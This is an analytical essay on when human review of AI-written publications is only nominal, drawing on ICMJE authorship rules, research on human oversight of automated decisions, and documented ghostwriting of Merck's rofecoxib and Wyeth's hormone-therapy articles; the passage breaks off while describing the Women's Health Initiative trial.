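# Nominal human oversight of AI-written publications and the lessons of medical ghostwriting

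## What a byline vouches for, and when human review is only nominal

A byline is the line in a published work that names its authors. In science and medicine, it gives them credit, which counts towards jobs, grants and reputation. It also identifies who answers for the work, so a reader, an editor or a court can ask that person where a figure came from, and that person has to correct it if it is wrong. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), opens with both functions. The ICMJE's recommendations set the standard for most leading medical journals. *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* (Matheson, 2016) put the number of journals that had adopted them at nearly 2,000.

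Few readers can rerun a clinical trial, so they rely on the reputation of whoever signed the report. A respected name is therefore worth money, and drug and chemical companies have paid for articles that professors signed after doing little of the work. Today a person can have an AI system write a research paper, a message to a patient or a court filing in minutes, and sign it after a glance. The motives are often quite different, but in both cases readers may learn very little from the name about who did the work or who checked it.

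### Ghostwriting and guest authorship

Ghostwriting, or ghost authorship, means not naming someone who contributed substantially to the research or the writing. Guest authorship, also known as honorary or gift authorship, means naming as an author someone who did too little of the work to qualify. In the published debate *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009), Gøtzsche describes the two as opposites that often occur together.

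In an invented case, a company that sells a blood-pressure drug wants a review article that plays down the risk of falls in older patients. It hires a medical communications company, a firm that plans, drafts and places medical articles for sponsors. A staff writer there spends six weeks on the manuscript. The firm then emails it to a well-known cardiologist, who reads it on a train, corrects one dosage and agrees to be listed as the sole author. The staff writer is called a ghost author, and the cardiologist a guest author. When the journal publishes the article, readers take the company's argument for a specialist's independent opinion.

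Guest authorship and ghostwriting can each occur without the other. A department head who signs every paper from the department is a guest author, even if the byline also lists everyone who did the work. A research team that runs its own trial and never mentions the freelancer who wrote it up has a ghostwriter but no guest author. Stern and Lemmens (2011), in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, worry less about the freelancer because the team kept control of the data and the analysis. They think plainly stating the writer's role is a sufficient remedy.

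Getting help with writing is not inherently deceptive. Under ICMJE's guidance, writing assistance, language editing and proofreading merit acknowledgement but do not alone qualify someone for authorship. Correcting a paper's grammar, whether a person or a program does it, doesn't change who vouches for its claims. The professional medical writers who took part in the debate with Gøtzsche and colleagues say that perhaps only half of medical research results are ever published in full, and that lack of time to write is one of the main reasons. Banning writers could leave more results unpublished.

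Researchers seem fairly relaxed about help from machines as well. *Nature* surveyed more than 5,000 of them in 2025, and 90% thought it acceptable to edit one's own paper with generative AI. Some 65% accepted an AI-written first draft, though most of those wanted authors to disclose it. (The figures come from a reader's comment under *The Ghost in the Machine*, a January 2026 essay by Anwar, a research consultant, on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen.)

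The line between help and authorship is harder to draw. Matheson quotes a 1995 exchange about it in the medical journal *JAMA*. DeBakey and DeBakey argued that writing a report is part of the thinking, because the writer may discover a vague thesis, a flaw in the experiment or a faulty analysis. They doubted that hired writers look for such problems. Flanagin and Rennie, editors at the journal, argued that many scientists need the help and that journals should have them disclose it. The ICMJE sided with the editors. Matheson, who has worked in the trade, thinks the DeBakeys understood writing better. Gøtzsche would make medical writers authors.

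One can accept the DeBakeys' point without wanting a ban. If authors catch many of their own mistakes while composing, an author who did not compose the text has to catch its mistakes by reviewing it carefully.

### Correctness, disclosure and answerability

If the cardiologist's article had thanked the writer by name and stated who paid, it would no longer be ghostwritten. The cardiologist would still be a guest author, and the article could still be wrong about falls. Whether a text is correct, whether its origin is disclosed and whether someone can answer for it are separate questions, and arguments about ghostwriting and AI text go wrong when people treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

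Stern and Lemmens concede that it will not always be easy to prove ghostwritten research false, and they base their legal argument on the false claim of authorship. Journals typically make all authors confirm in writing that they meet the authorship criteria. A guest author who signs that form knowingly makes a false statement and gains a valuable credential by it, which in their view is fraud. That argument would apply even if every line of the article were accurate. They contrast this with a case against the maker of the drug Natrecor, in which the US government alleged that the company had sponsored ghostwritten articles to support unapproved uses. As they read that case, the unwarranted claims in the articles, rather than the false authorship, supported the allegations.

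Disclosure, meaning a published statement of who or what helped produce a work and who paid for it, lets readers decide how far to trust a text, but it does not make the text right. Even complete disclosure can leave a false impression. Matheson objects that a journal can record a company's role in full, but in small print beneath a byline that lists a professor first. A note that an AI system helped with the drafting has a similar limit, since readers cannot tell from it whether anyone checked the draft.

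A person is answerable for a text if they can explain its claims, trace them to their sources and correct them. Anwar proposes roughly this test for AI-written passages, under which an author who cannot defend a section's core claims or trace its sources must rewrite or substantiate it. Anwar also wants authors to be able to reproduce what the AI system wrote, but this is a poorer test because the same prompt can yield different text each time. An answerable author may well be wrong, but there is then a way to find out how the error got in.

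### What the ICMJE requires of an author

ICMJE turns answerability into a rule by reserving authorship for people who meet all of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically "for important intellectual content".
3. They gave final approval to the version for publication.
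4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

Anyone who meets only some of the authorship criteria belongs in the acknowledgements. The criteria come from medicine and fit some fields better than others. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* records growing concern about treating them as universal.

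A person can satisfy final approval and the agreement to be accountable just by signing. People can approve a file they have not opened, and the agreement is a promise about the future that requires no work when it is made. A substantial contribution takes more than a signature, because it consists of work done before there was anything to sign.

Critical review also takes real work, but that work may leave no trace in the manuscript. Until May 2023, the ICMJE criterion read "revising". *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023), from the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA), reports that the ICMJE changed the word to "reviewing" because some authors thought they had to alter a manuscript even when they agreed with it. The new wording is fairer to a co-author who reads every line and finds nothing to change, but the manuscript alone can't distinguish that co-author from one who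 never read it.

Stern and Lemmens, writing under the older wording, held that a person who merely reads an article and offers minor comments meets neither the contribution nor the revision requirement. Under the present wording, the cardiologist on the train would meet the review requirement with a truly critical reading, but would still fail on contribution. Matheson (2011), in *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship*, pointed out that the sign-off requirement also lets a company do most of the research and all the writing, yet stay off the byline by leaving final approval to an academic.

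### Why only humans can sign

The ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a work. Its *Use of AI by Authors* concludes that humans are responsible for whatever they submit with AI help. This is a sound way to assign responsibility for errors, but it does not show whether anyone checked for them.

The gap is wider with AI than it was with human ghostwriters. The cardiologist's ghostwriter knew what the draft left out and on whose instructions, and a court could question that person. An editor who discovered the arrangement could also add the ghostwriter to the byline, which is the usual remedy for a missing author, according to Anwar. When an AI system wrote the draft, there is no other writer to question, and the ban on AI authors rules out adding the system to the byline. Any assurance the byline gives depends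 on what the signatory did before approving the text.

Anwar calls undeclared AI drafting a new form of ghost authorship. This is only partly right, because a chatbot has no career interest in staying hidden and there is usually no sponsor with a drug to sell. The comparison with ghostwriting may fit the human better than the chatbot, since a person who types a prompt, skims the result and signs it is in much the same position as a guest author.

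### Nominal and substantive oversight

Oversight is nominal when a human's approval is on record but involved no review that could find or change what was wrong. It is substantive when the reviewer has the evidence, competence, time and authority to correct or stop a publication, and uses them. Most research on this distinction concerns automated decisions about benefits, hiring or medical treatment, where officials and clinicians approve a system's recommendations. The conditions for substantive oversight apply to publications with little change, and an outsider can check each of them.

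A reviewer first needs the evidence, because someone who sees only the finished text can judge little beyond whether it reads well. In January, the ICMJE (2026) added a rule that all authors should be able to review the data behind a study's results. Where academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data. Ten years earlier, by Matheson's account, many academic authors on industry trials saw only a summary that the company had prepared. An explanation from the machine cannot replace the evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation.

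A reviewer also needs the competence to recognise an error, but even competent reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected.

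Time is the easiest condition to measure. A person who approves forty pages in four minutes has not reviewed them, whatever their qualifications. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift and whether they are free of other tasks while they review.

Authority means that the reviewer's objection can change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. In 2020 Ofqual, Britain's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter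 how the regulator applied the algorithm. An author similarly lacks authority if a sponsor may decline their corrections.

People can have all of this and still approve things without properly checking them. Sterz and colleagues therefore include "fitting intentions" among their own conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to intervene, sufficient knowledge and self-control. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed them without proper review.

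Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. If so, a reviewer who could have checked and did not is plainly to blame. A reviewer who never had the evidence or the power to object has more of an excuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this position as having the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. The excuse is weaker for authors than for welfare clerks, because an author can usually refuse to sign.

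A person can oversee one part of a job substantively and another only nominally. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager whose software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but studies the greens and rejects the reds after a glance. The regulator considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. An author who checks the results of an AI-drafted paper line by line but accepts its reference list unread does much the same, and the author's final approval covers both parts equally.

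## Merck's papers on the painkiller rofecoxib

Lawsuits over the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, made public many of the drafts, invoices and emails behind journal articles about the drug. Readers do not normally see such documents. Merck launched the drug in 1999 and sold $2.3 billion worth of it in 2003. The company withdrew it in September 2004, after several studies showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Brown (2008) put the number of lawsuits at 26,500 in *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*, a Washington Post report. Merck had by then set up a $4.85 billion fund to settle the claims, without admitting that Vioxx had caused any heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

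Merck provided millions of internal documents for two of these cases. Joseph Ross and three other physicians, all of whom had consulted for the plaintiffs, searched the documents to find out who had really written the articles about the drug. They published the results in *JAMA* as *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (2008).

### The search and the 96 articles

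A keyword search found about 20,000 documents, most of them from between 1996 and 2004. Ross read them, with the co-authors checking a selection, and judged about 250 relevant. The team then examined 96 published articles, of which 24 reported clinical trials and 72 reviewed existing research.

Some of the 96 articles may not have been ghostwritten. An article could be listed because Merck staff had discussed it before publication and proposed an outside academic as an author, which doesn't prove that anyone else wrote it. A commentator in The Rheumatologist, a magazine for members of the American College of Rheumatology (ACR), searched the same documents and confirmed some of the examples. But the only document that named one ACR member whose review was listed was an old grant request, which someone else had sent to a different drug company and which only cited the member's work. Searches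 for another member's name and article title found nothing.

Hawkey, who had written four of the listed reviews, protested in a letter to *JAMA*, quoted in the blog post *No Denying the Haunting of the Medical Literature* (2008). He wrote that journals had invited the reviews independently and that the only contact with Merck was a routine request for sources.

Merck said many of the claims in *JAMA* were "false, misleading or lack[ed] context", stressed that trial lawyers had hired the researchers, and complained that it had no chance to respond before publication. Brown confirms that the researchers did not ask the authors they named for their side either. That was a failing, since a few phone calls might have cleared some of them. The lawyers' payments are a good reason to check how the researchers read the documents. Outsiders can do so because the journal's editors, DeAngelis and Fontanarosa,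 insisted on having all the documents behind the study put online, as they explain in *Impugning the Integrity of Medical Science*.

Even if the team read every document correctly, the documents could not show how common ghostwriting was in medicine, because they concern one drug and the team selected them for mentioning authorship. Estimating its frequency requires surveys.

### Trial reports drafted at Merck

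The documents show that Merck employees wrote the manuscripts for trial reports, sometimes with a hired firm, and that the company then recruited outside academics, often as first and second authors. Ross and colleagues found 20 trial articles whose first draft Merck had assigned to one of its own employees, and 16 of these were published with an outside academic as first author. But The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that one Merck scientist had suggested in an email that a colleague should be first author because "you have done virtually all of the writing".

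The clearest description of this route comes from Jeffrey Lisse, a University of Arizona rheumatologist who was first author of the main paper on ADVANTAGE, a Vioxx trial. Health Imaging's *Vioxx ADVANTAGE trial revealed as a marketing scheme; docs prepped for media* repeats what Lisse told the New York Times, which was that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and approached Lisse once it was over. Merck wrote the initial paper and sent it to Lisse for editing. Lisse had no role in collecting or analysing the data.

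The paper, published in 2003, reported five heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and one among those taking the comparison drug naproxen, a difference too small to be statistically significant. It did not mention that three participants had died of cardiac causes, according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*. A senior Merck scientist had concluded that Vioxx probably caused one of those deaths, that of a 73-year-old woman, but the company recorded the cause as unknown. A Merck lawyer said the company had given regulators all its trial data and that emails about the woman's death reflected a legitimate scientific debate.

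Lisse may have edited the manuscript conscientiously, but he could not have found a missing death without the patient records, or at least a full list of deaths to compare with the draft.

### Reviews drafted by hired firms

Merck's marketing staff planned the review articles and paid medical communications companies to write them. Academics then signed them, often as sole author. In one email, the firm Scientific Therapeutics Information updated Merck on eight manuscripts, listing an "intended" author, an intended journal and a delivery date for each. Ross and colleagues matched seven of the eight to published reviews, each with a single academic author.

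Most of the money went to the writers. A second firm, Health Science Communications, billed Merck $23,841 for a 20-page review for cardiologists, its authors still "TBD" (to be determined). The academics who signed articles got $750 to $2,500. At least one person thought even that was improper. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley says new reports buttress effort for greater transparency from drug makers* (2008) contains an August 2000 email in which a Northwestern University professor declined payment for work on a manuscript. An employee of Scientific Therapeutics Information noted that the offer had been $2,000 and asked colleagues whether to issue the check as a research grant instead.

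In another message, an author said he or she was forwarding "the entire packet" for an article that a journal had returned for revision, so that the firm could rewrite it. Authors normally have to defend their claims to other experts during peer review. Here the author seems to have passed even that job to the hired writers, although he or she may also have sent them some instructions.

James Fitzpatrick, a lawyer for Merck, told Brown that the company sometimes had an outside firm compile the literature and write a first draft, "much the way a professor would use a research assistant". But a professor chooses the topic, hires the assistant and can throw the draft away, whereas Merck had chosen the topic, paid the writer and could look for another professor if the first one refused. DeAngelis and Fontanarosa write that an initial draft sets the tone of a manuscript. A reviewer who starts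 from a company's draft also has to notice missing studies, which is harder than noticing a mistake on the page.

The Chronicle tried to reach the seven academics whose reviews matched the firm's list. Two answered, and both denied lending their names to ghostwritten work. Mark Fendrick of the University of Michigan had developed an outline with the firm but said he did the writing himself, without contact with Merck. Noor Gajraj, formerly of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, said that no firm had helped. Ross found both accounts "hard to believe". The email makes them surprising, but a list of intended authors is evidence of a plan, and an academic could have turned down the firm's draft and written a new one. Brown called the evidence of ghostwriting circumstantial, which seems fair for these two authors, though the invoice for an article without an author is much harder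 to explain away.

Disclosure was also worse for reviews. Of the 24 trial articles, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of the 72 reviews disclosed either that Merck had sponsored the article or whether the author had received money from the company. Authors were not always to blame for a missing statement. DeAngelis and Fontanarosa point out that some authors had received no money from Merck, some journals didn't require a disclosure, and others received one and chose not to print it.

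A funding statement also did not necessarily reveal who wrote the text. In January 2002, *JAMA* published a paper on a Vioxx trial that disclosed Merck's sponsorship, the three authors who worked for Merck and the funding of the other two. It did not disclose that Scientific Therapeutics Information had written the manuscript.

### Trial 078 and its three outside authors

Ross and colleagues chose a trial called protocol 078, which Merck ran to find out whether Vioxx could delay Alzheimer's disease, to illustrate guest authorship. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) describes the design. Investigators at 46 US sites enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking that often precedes dementia, and randomly assigned them to Vioxx or a placebo. Merck had planned a two-year trial but extended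 it to four years because fewer people than expected were developing the disease. Those on Vioxx were diagnosed with Alzheimer's at about 1.46 times the rate of those on placebo.

A draft of the trial report in the litigation documents listed only Merck authors, with "External author?" in first place. The published version, *A randomized, double-blind, study of rofecoxib in patients with mild cognitive impairment* (Thal, Ferris and colleagues, 2005), has eleven authors, eight of them Merck employees. The first three were not listed on the draft: Leon Thal of the University of California at San Diego, Steven Ferris of New York University, and Louis Kirby of a contract research organisation (a company that runs trials for sponsors). The results had barely changed from the draft. Ross inferred that the paper was essentially finished before Merck recruited the three.

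In American Medical News' *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008), Ferris said that the researchers might have a valid point about guest authorship but had picked the wrong example. He had sat on a committee that reviewed the clinical records of 195 patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's during the trial, a paid task that took many hours. Ferris, Kirby and a colleague named Galasko wrote in a letter to *JAMA* that Thal, who had died in 2007, had conceived and designed the study, and that Kirby had enrolled 109 patients. Merck's co-authors discussed the results with Thal and Ferris in June and July 2003 and wrote the first draft in August. In September the company formally invited the three outsiders to be authors. According to the letter, each of them critically reviewed the complete statistical report and helped to revise the final manuscript.

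These dates support Ross's claim that a full draft existed before the invitation. *No Denying the Haunting of the Medical Literature* notes that the letter never denied that Merck wrote it. But the dates weaken the inference that the three had done little. Designing a trial easily satisfies the first ICMJE criterion, a substantial contribution to the research, and deciding which patients had developed the disease probably does too. Enrolling 109 of 1,457 patients is a weaker basis for meeting it. If the letter is accurate, at least Thal and Ferris were real contributors to the study, so "guest" is the wrong word for them. The byline could still mislead, because many readers assume that the first author led the writing.

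### What a comparison of drafts can show

Comparing a draft with the published article shows who had the text first. Any sentence in the August 2003 draft was written before an outsider had accepted authorship, although an idea in it could have come from a conversation with Thal in July. The comparison also shows how much of the wording changed afterwards, which gives a rough upper limit on how much the new authors could have written.

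Comparing drafts is a poor measure of what the outside authors did besides changing the text. Later drafts don't show work on the design or the diagnoses, corrections that an outside author proposed and the company rejected, or careful reading that ended in agreement.

The discussion section of a trial report is also a better place to look for an outsider's influence than the results, because the authors decide there what the numbers mean. The results should not change once the statisticians have run the planned analysis, and an author who changed many of them would have to explain why.

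Matching drafts would be far stronger evidence with reviews than with trial reports, because a review has no patients to enrol or diagnoses to check. The work consists of choosing studies, weighing them and writing, so a signatory whose published review matched a firm's draft would have little other work to claim. Dated drafts could have settled the dispute over Fendrick's and Gajraj's articles in either direction. Emails with comments, or a record of who had opened the trial data and when, would help with both reviews and trial reports.

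### The deaths in the published paper

The way the trial 078 paper reported deaths is a better test of the outside authors' review than the amount of text they changed. The paper reported 24 deaths among patients on Vioxx and 15 among those on placebo, counting people who were taking the pills or had stopped within the previous two weeks. It then reported later deaths, 17 in the Vioxx group and 5 in the placebo group. Together, that makes 41 deaths against 20, in groups of almost equal size. The paper included no statistical test of the difference and concluded that Vioxx was "generally well tolerated".

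Merck had run such a test years earlier, in April 2001, while the trial was still under way. A company statistician counted every death by the patient's assigned group, even if the patient had stopped taking the pills. This method, called intention-to-treat analysis, picks up delayed harm but also includes deaths unrelated to the drug. In trial 078, the risk of death was about 2.5 times as high in the Vioxx group. When the analysis included a similar trial in people who already had Alzheimer's, there were 34 deaths in the Vioxx groups and 12 in the comparison groups, roughly a threefold risk.

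Three months later Merck gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a count of 29 deaths against 17, which left out many of the later deaths. Merck did not submit the intention-to-treat data until 2003. Fitzpatrick defended Merck by saying it had told the FDA it was still collecting data, and that the disparity was already clear from the deaths on treatment. Kronmal, who worked for a plaintiff's lawyer, later reanalysed the complete data from both trials and found 57 deaths against 29, still about double the risk.

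The 2005 paper's own figures were enough for an author to question the phrase "generally well tolerated", even without Merck's internal memo. If the three outsiders did review the full statistical report, they had the evidence and surely the competence to object. The fact that the phrase stayed in counts against their review more than the unchanged results do, and would even if they had written the draft themselves. They may have objected and lost the argument to eight co-authors from Merck. The wording probably influenced few prescriptions, since the paper came out nine months after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

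On the day the *JAMA* articles appeared, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Merck which of the paper's authors had known about the April 2001 analysis, and whether the company had given it to the academics. In 2001 Merck had a legitimate reason to withhold the analysis, because investigators in an ongoing trial are not supposed to know which group is doing worse. That reason no longer applied when Merck asked the academics to put their names to the results.

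## Wyeth's commissioned articles on hormone therapy

Readers can rarely use the Vioxx documents to trace a review article from the first idea to publication. Lawsuits over hormone therapy uncovered a fuller set of documents from Wyeth, which made the hormone pills Premarin and Prempro, and from DesignWrite, the medical communications company Wyeth hired to promote the pills.

Doctors have prescribed Premarin, which contains oestrogens, for hot flashes since 1942. In 1975 researchers linked oestrogen to an eightfold increase in cancer of the lining of the womb. Adding a second hormone, a progestin, counteracted that risk. Prempro, which US regulators approved in 1995, combines the two hormones. Many studies suggested that hormone therapy also protected against heart disease and other conditions.

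More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancers that developed during treatment with Prempro. According to *Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, James Szaller, came across documents about ghostwriting. *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* asked the court to release them, and in July 2009 a federal judge made about 1,500 documents public.

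In *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, Fugh-Berman (2010) used documents from the litigation against Wyeth to show how marketing messages got into medical articles. She had been a paid expert witness in that litigation but took no payment for the article. Her comparisons of planned and published text rely on an unpublished manuscript by Szaller to prove who wrote what. Readers can check her quotations in online archives. But Callaway reported in *Questions over ghostwriting in drug industry* that many thousands of other documents remained sealed, so Fugh-Berman's examples are better evidence of what happened to particular articles than of how a typical author behaved.

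### One article from outline to print

In 1996 DesignWrite sent Wyeth a proposal with a typical timetable for a journal article, which Fugh-Berman (2009), in *Ghostwriting 101*, reproduces:

1. DesignWrite prepares an outline (two weeks) and Wyeth reviews it (two weeks).
2. DesignWrite writes a first draft (four to eight weeks) and Wyeth reviews that too (two weeks).
3. DesignWrite turns Wyeth's comments into a second draft (two to three weeks).
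4. The "selected author" reviews the second draft (two weeks).
5. DesignWrite works in the author's comments (two weeks) and helps to submit the article to a journal (two weeks).
6. DesignWrite answers the journal's peer reviewers and resubmits (two weeks).

On this schedule, Wyeth and DesignWrite work on the article for 12 to 17 weeks before its author sees it, and the author then gets two weeks. Sometimes a manuscript was ready before it had an author. In November 2003, according to the *PLoS Medicine* editorial, a DesignWrite writer thanked everyone who had approved a group of manuscripts on another Wyeth hormone product, then complained of having had "no word on authors" for one of them.

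The documents on a review called "Can a Healthy Endothelium Influence the Cardiovascular Effects of Hormone Replacement Therapy?" show the process in detail. Klausner, in *DIDA*, put them in order for an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. The review's main message was that women should start oestrogen early to keep the endothelium, the inner lining of the blood vessels, healthy. In August 2000 DesignWrite contracted Stephen Gutkin, who ran his own writing business, to write eight to ten pages under that title. It paid him for the outline on 12 September. According to a document dated 27 September, DesignWrite had approached a professor, Kwang Kon Koh, about being the author, but this still "needs to be confirmed".

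On 13 October a DesignWrite editor told Gutkin that "anything that doesn't bolster the main message" could be cut, except Koh's additions, which would probably have to stay "no matter what". Koh evidently contributed something, but the title, the outline and the main message were in place before Koh agreed to take part, and Koh could not tell from the draft what the editor had wanted to cut.

Gutkin revised the manuscript again in January 2001. In April, Koh suggested listing Karen Mittleman, a DesignWrite employee who supervised its writers, as a co-author. The article published in 2003 did not list Mittleman as an author but acknowledged her "editorial assistance." It did not mention Gutkin, whom Koh may never have heard of.

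DesignWrite's writers also dealt with peer reviewers, as Merck's hired writers seem to have done for at least one rofecoxib article. Fugh-Berman reports that when a reviewer wanted to change a statement that there was no "definitive causal relationship" between oestrogen and breast cancer risk, they replied that the suggestion "is not justified". In another case, the writer asked the author how to respond, and the author sent a slide that "obviously needs 'cleaning up'".

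Wyeth said that some authors were involved earlier. The Senate Finance Committee's *Ghostwriting in Medical Literature* (2010) summarises Wyeth's account of three articles on breast cancer. In two cases, according to Wyeth, the authors commented on the outline as well as the drafts, and in the third the author seems to have started with the first draft. Commenting on an outline gives an author a real chance to change the argument, but the company still chooses the subject.

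### Prices and volume

In 1996 DesignWrite listed a price of $20,000 for a review article, which later rose to $25,000. A clinical trial report cost $16,000. By 2003 the firm was charging $10,000 to edit a manuscript that an author or another agency had written. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that authors received anything for signing.

In 1997 DesignWrite took on 20 reviews, worth $400,000 at the listed price. The Center for Health Journalism's *The Mittleman Files, Part 2* (2009), based on Mittleman's testimony, reports that DesignWrite once had 41 Wyeth reviews in progress. Between 1997 and 2003 its work on the Premarin family of drugs produced over 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters for scientific meetings. Wyeth counted 44 reviews by outside experts with "publication support" from DesignWrite.

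Reviews were worth the higher price partly because they did not need new data. US law forbids companies to promote a drug for unapproved uses, but regulators do not treat journal articles as promotion. A review could therefore discuss using hormones to prevent Alzheimer's disease, which an advertisement could not do. One planning document assigned the publications team to identify gaps in the data and then fill them "with review papers".

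### The breast-health supplement

A journal supplement is a separately bound publication that carries the journal's name. Companies often sponsor them, and peer reviewers seldom see them. DesignWrite recommended supplements to Wyeth because they made it easier to "tailor your marketing message".

In April 2001 the two companies held a forum on breast cancer in Philadelphia. They assigned the speakers' topics and wrote "key messages" for the talks, one of which was that the evidence linking hormone therapy to breast cancer "is weak". DesignWrite then drafted articles from the speakers' slides. The articles appeared that October as *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Breast Health*, a supplement to the journal *Women's Health in Primary Care*. Two reviewers for the journal did comment on this supplement, and DesignWrite asked Wyeth's marketing department for suggestions on how to reply. One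 of the reviewers later signed a ghostwritten article for Wyeth.

Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as continuing education for doctors. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians. It disclosed an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, which received $25,000 per article.

Leon Speroff, an obstetrics professor in Oregon, signed the article about studies of hormones and breast cancer risk. Fugh-Berman sets the messages planned for it beside the published text:

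| Planned message | Published text |
|---|---|
| Recent studies suggest "the possibility of a slightly increased risk" with long-term use | If there is an increased risk, it "must be small" |
| The results of the many studies "are not consistent or uniform" | Recent studies "continue the pattern of inconsistency" |
| "Mortality data, detection bias, more treatable tumors" | Even studies that find a higher risk suggest, "paradoxically, a better outcome" |

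All three points remained in different wording, and the first became more reassuring. Speroff may already have held these views, so the match does not prove that he gave in to anyone. The plan also called for a discussion of studies that did find a link. His emails are better evidence of his part in the writing. In May 2001, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Doctors Behaving Badly* (2009), he told DesignWrite that "you did a super job of writing this paper". When reporters asked him about the arrangement in 2009, he said there was "nothing dishonest" in it.

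The patient handout that came with the supplement reflected a suggestion from Jamie Durocher of Wyeth Marketing, who proposed telling readers that women who develop cancer on hormone therapy have "a less virulent cancer". The published handout told patients that these women tend to have smaller, "less aggressive" tumours, an implication that Fugh-Berman calls false.

### Sandra Leiblum's corrections

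Gloria Bachmann, an associate dean at a New Jersey medical school, told DesignWrite that it had written "an A plus article". The article appeared under her name with hardly a word changed. Her co-author on another DesignWrite review, about hormones and sexuality after menopause, was much harder to please.

Mittleman had described the arrangement to this co-author, Sandra Leiblum, in an email. "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" she wrote, and promised "complete editorial control". Leiblum asked whether that meant she would be more of an editor than the main writer. After receiving a draft, she objected that the outline contained "many factual errors". She also thought it gave too much weight to hormones and too little to women's relationships. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had incorporated her many changes.

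Leiblum's oversight was substantive, even though somebody else had written the text. She knew the subject well enough to find the mistakes, and because she had not yet agreed to sign, DesignWrite had to fix them or lose her as an author. An author who agrees to sign before reading the draft gives up much of that leverage.

Her corrections also cast doubt on articles whose authors asked for few changes or none, because DesignWrite is unlikely to have made factual errors only in the article by the one author who objected to them.

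Even so, the 2004 review linked the loss of oestrogen to lower self-esteem and less sexual desire, and Fugh-Berman counts it among the articles that carried Wyeth's messages. Leiblum may well have agreed with that passage, where the claim is only that the changes "may contribute". But even thorough correction of a draft is a poor way to question the choice of topic. Wyeth wanted articles about the effects of losing oestrogen, and an accurate one still served that purpose.

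### How far editorial control went

The ABA Journal's *Wyeth Paid for Articles Promoting Use of Company's Hormone-Replacement Drugs* reports that Michael Platt, DesignWrite's president, repeated the promise of "complete editorial control" after the documents came out. KFF Health News' *Sen. Grassley Sends Letters to Wyeth, Medical Communications Firm* records that a Wyeth spokesperson had said in 2008 that the articles then in question had unpaid authors with the final say over the content. Leiblum's experience supports both claims, as does the instruction to leave Koh's additions alone.

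Other documents suggest that authors did not have complete control over their articles. In 2002 an author wanted to shorten an article on early bone loss and adapt it for "a practical audience". Attendees at a publications meeting discussed the request and agreed, as long as the article still called hormone therapy "the most cost-effective therapy for preventing bone loss". Another author submitted a manuscript to a journal "unilaterally". DesignWrite then sent him an updated draft and reported that he would try to work its revisions into the paper "where possible".

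Fugh-Berman concludes that authors could generally make changes as long as they kept the marketing messages. The bone-loss article is her clearest evidence, but she cites no case in which Wyeth overruled an author who tried to remove a message. Perhaps few authors tried, because Wyeth and DesignWrite often decided on the message first and could then look for an expert likely to agree with it.

DesignWrite could also replace an author who was slow or unwilling. It told one busy academic that, although comments would be "extremely important to us", it could offer the paper to someone else. When a substitute is available, an author who refuses to sign protects their own reputation but may not stop the article.

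Reusing a draft could also undo an author's corrections. In October 1999, Gerald Burr of Wyeth was asked whether the company could reuse papers it had commissioned. He suggested giving new authors Karen Mittleman's draft from before the first author changed it, because "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication". The new author would then have to catch any mistakes the first had already corrected.

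### The articles' claims and the 2002 trial

*Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues, 2011) describes the Women's Health Initiative as the largest randomised, placebo-controlled trial of hormone therapy ever performed, with more than 26,000 women enrolled. In 2002 the trial's investigators stopped the part that tested oestrogen with a progestin because of harm. The treatment raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease, although it reduced fractures.

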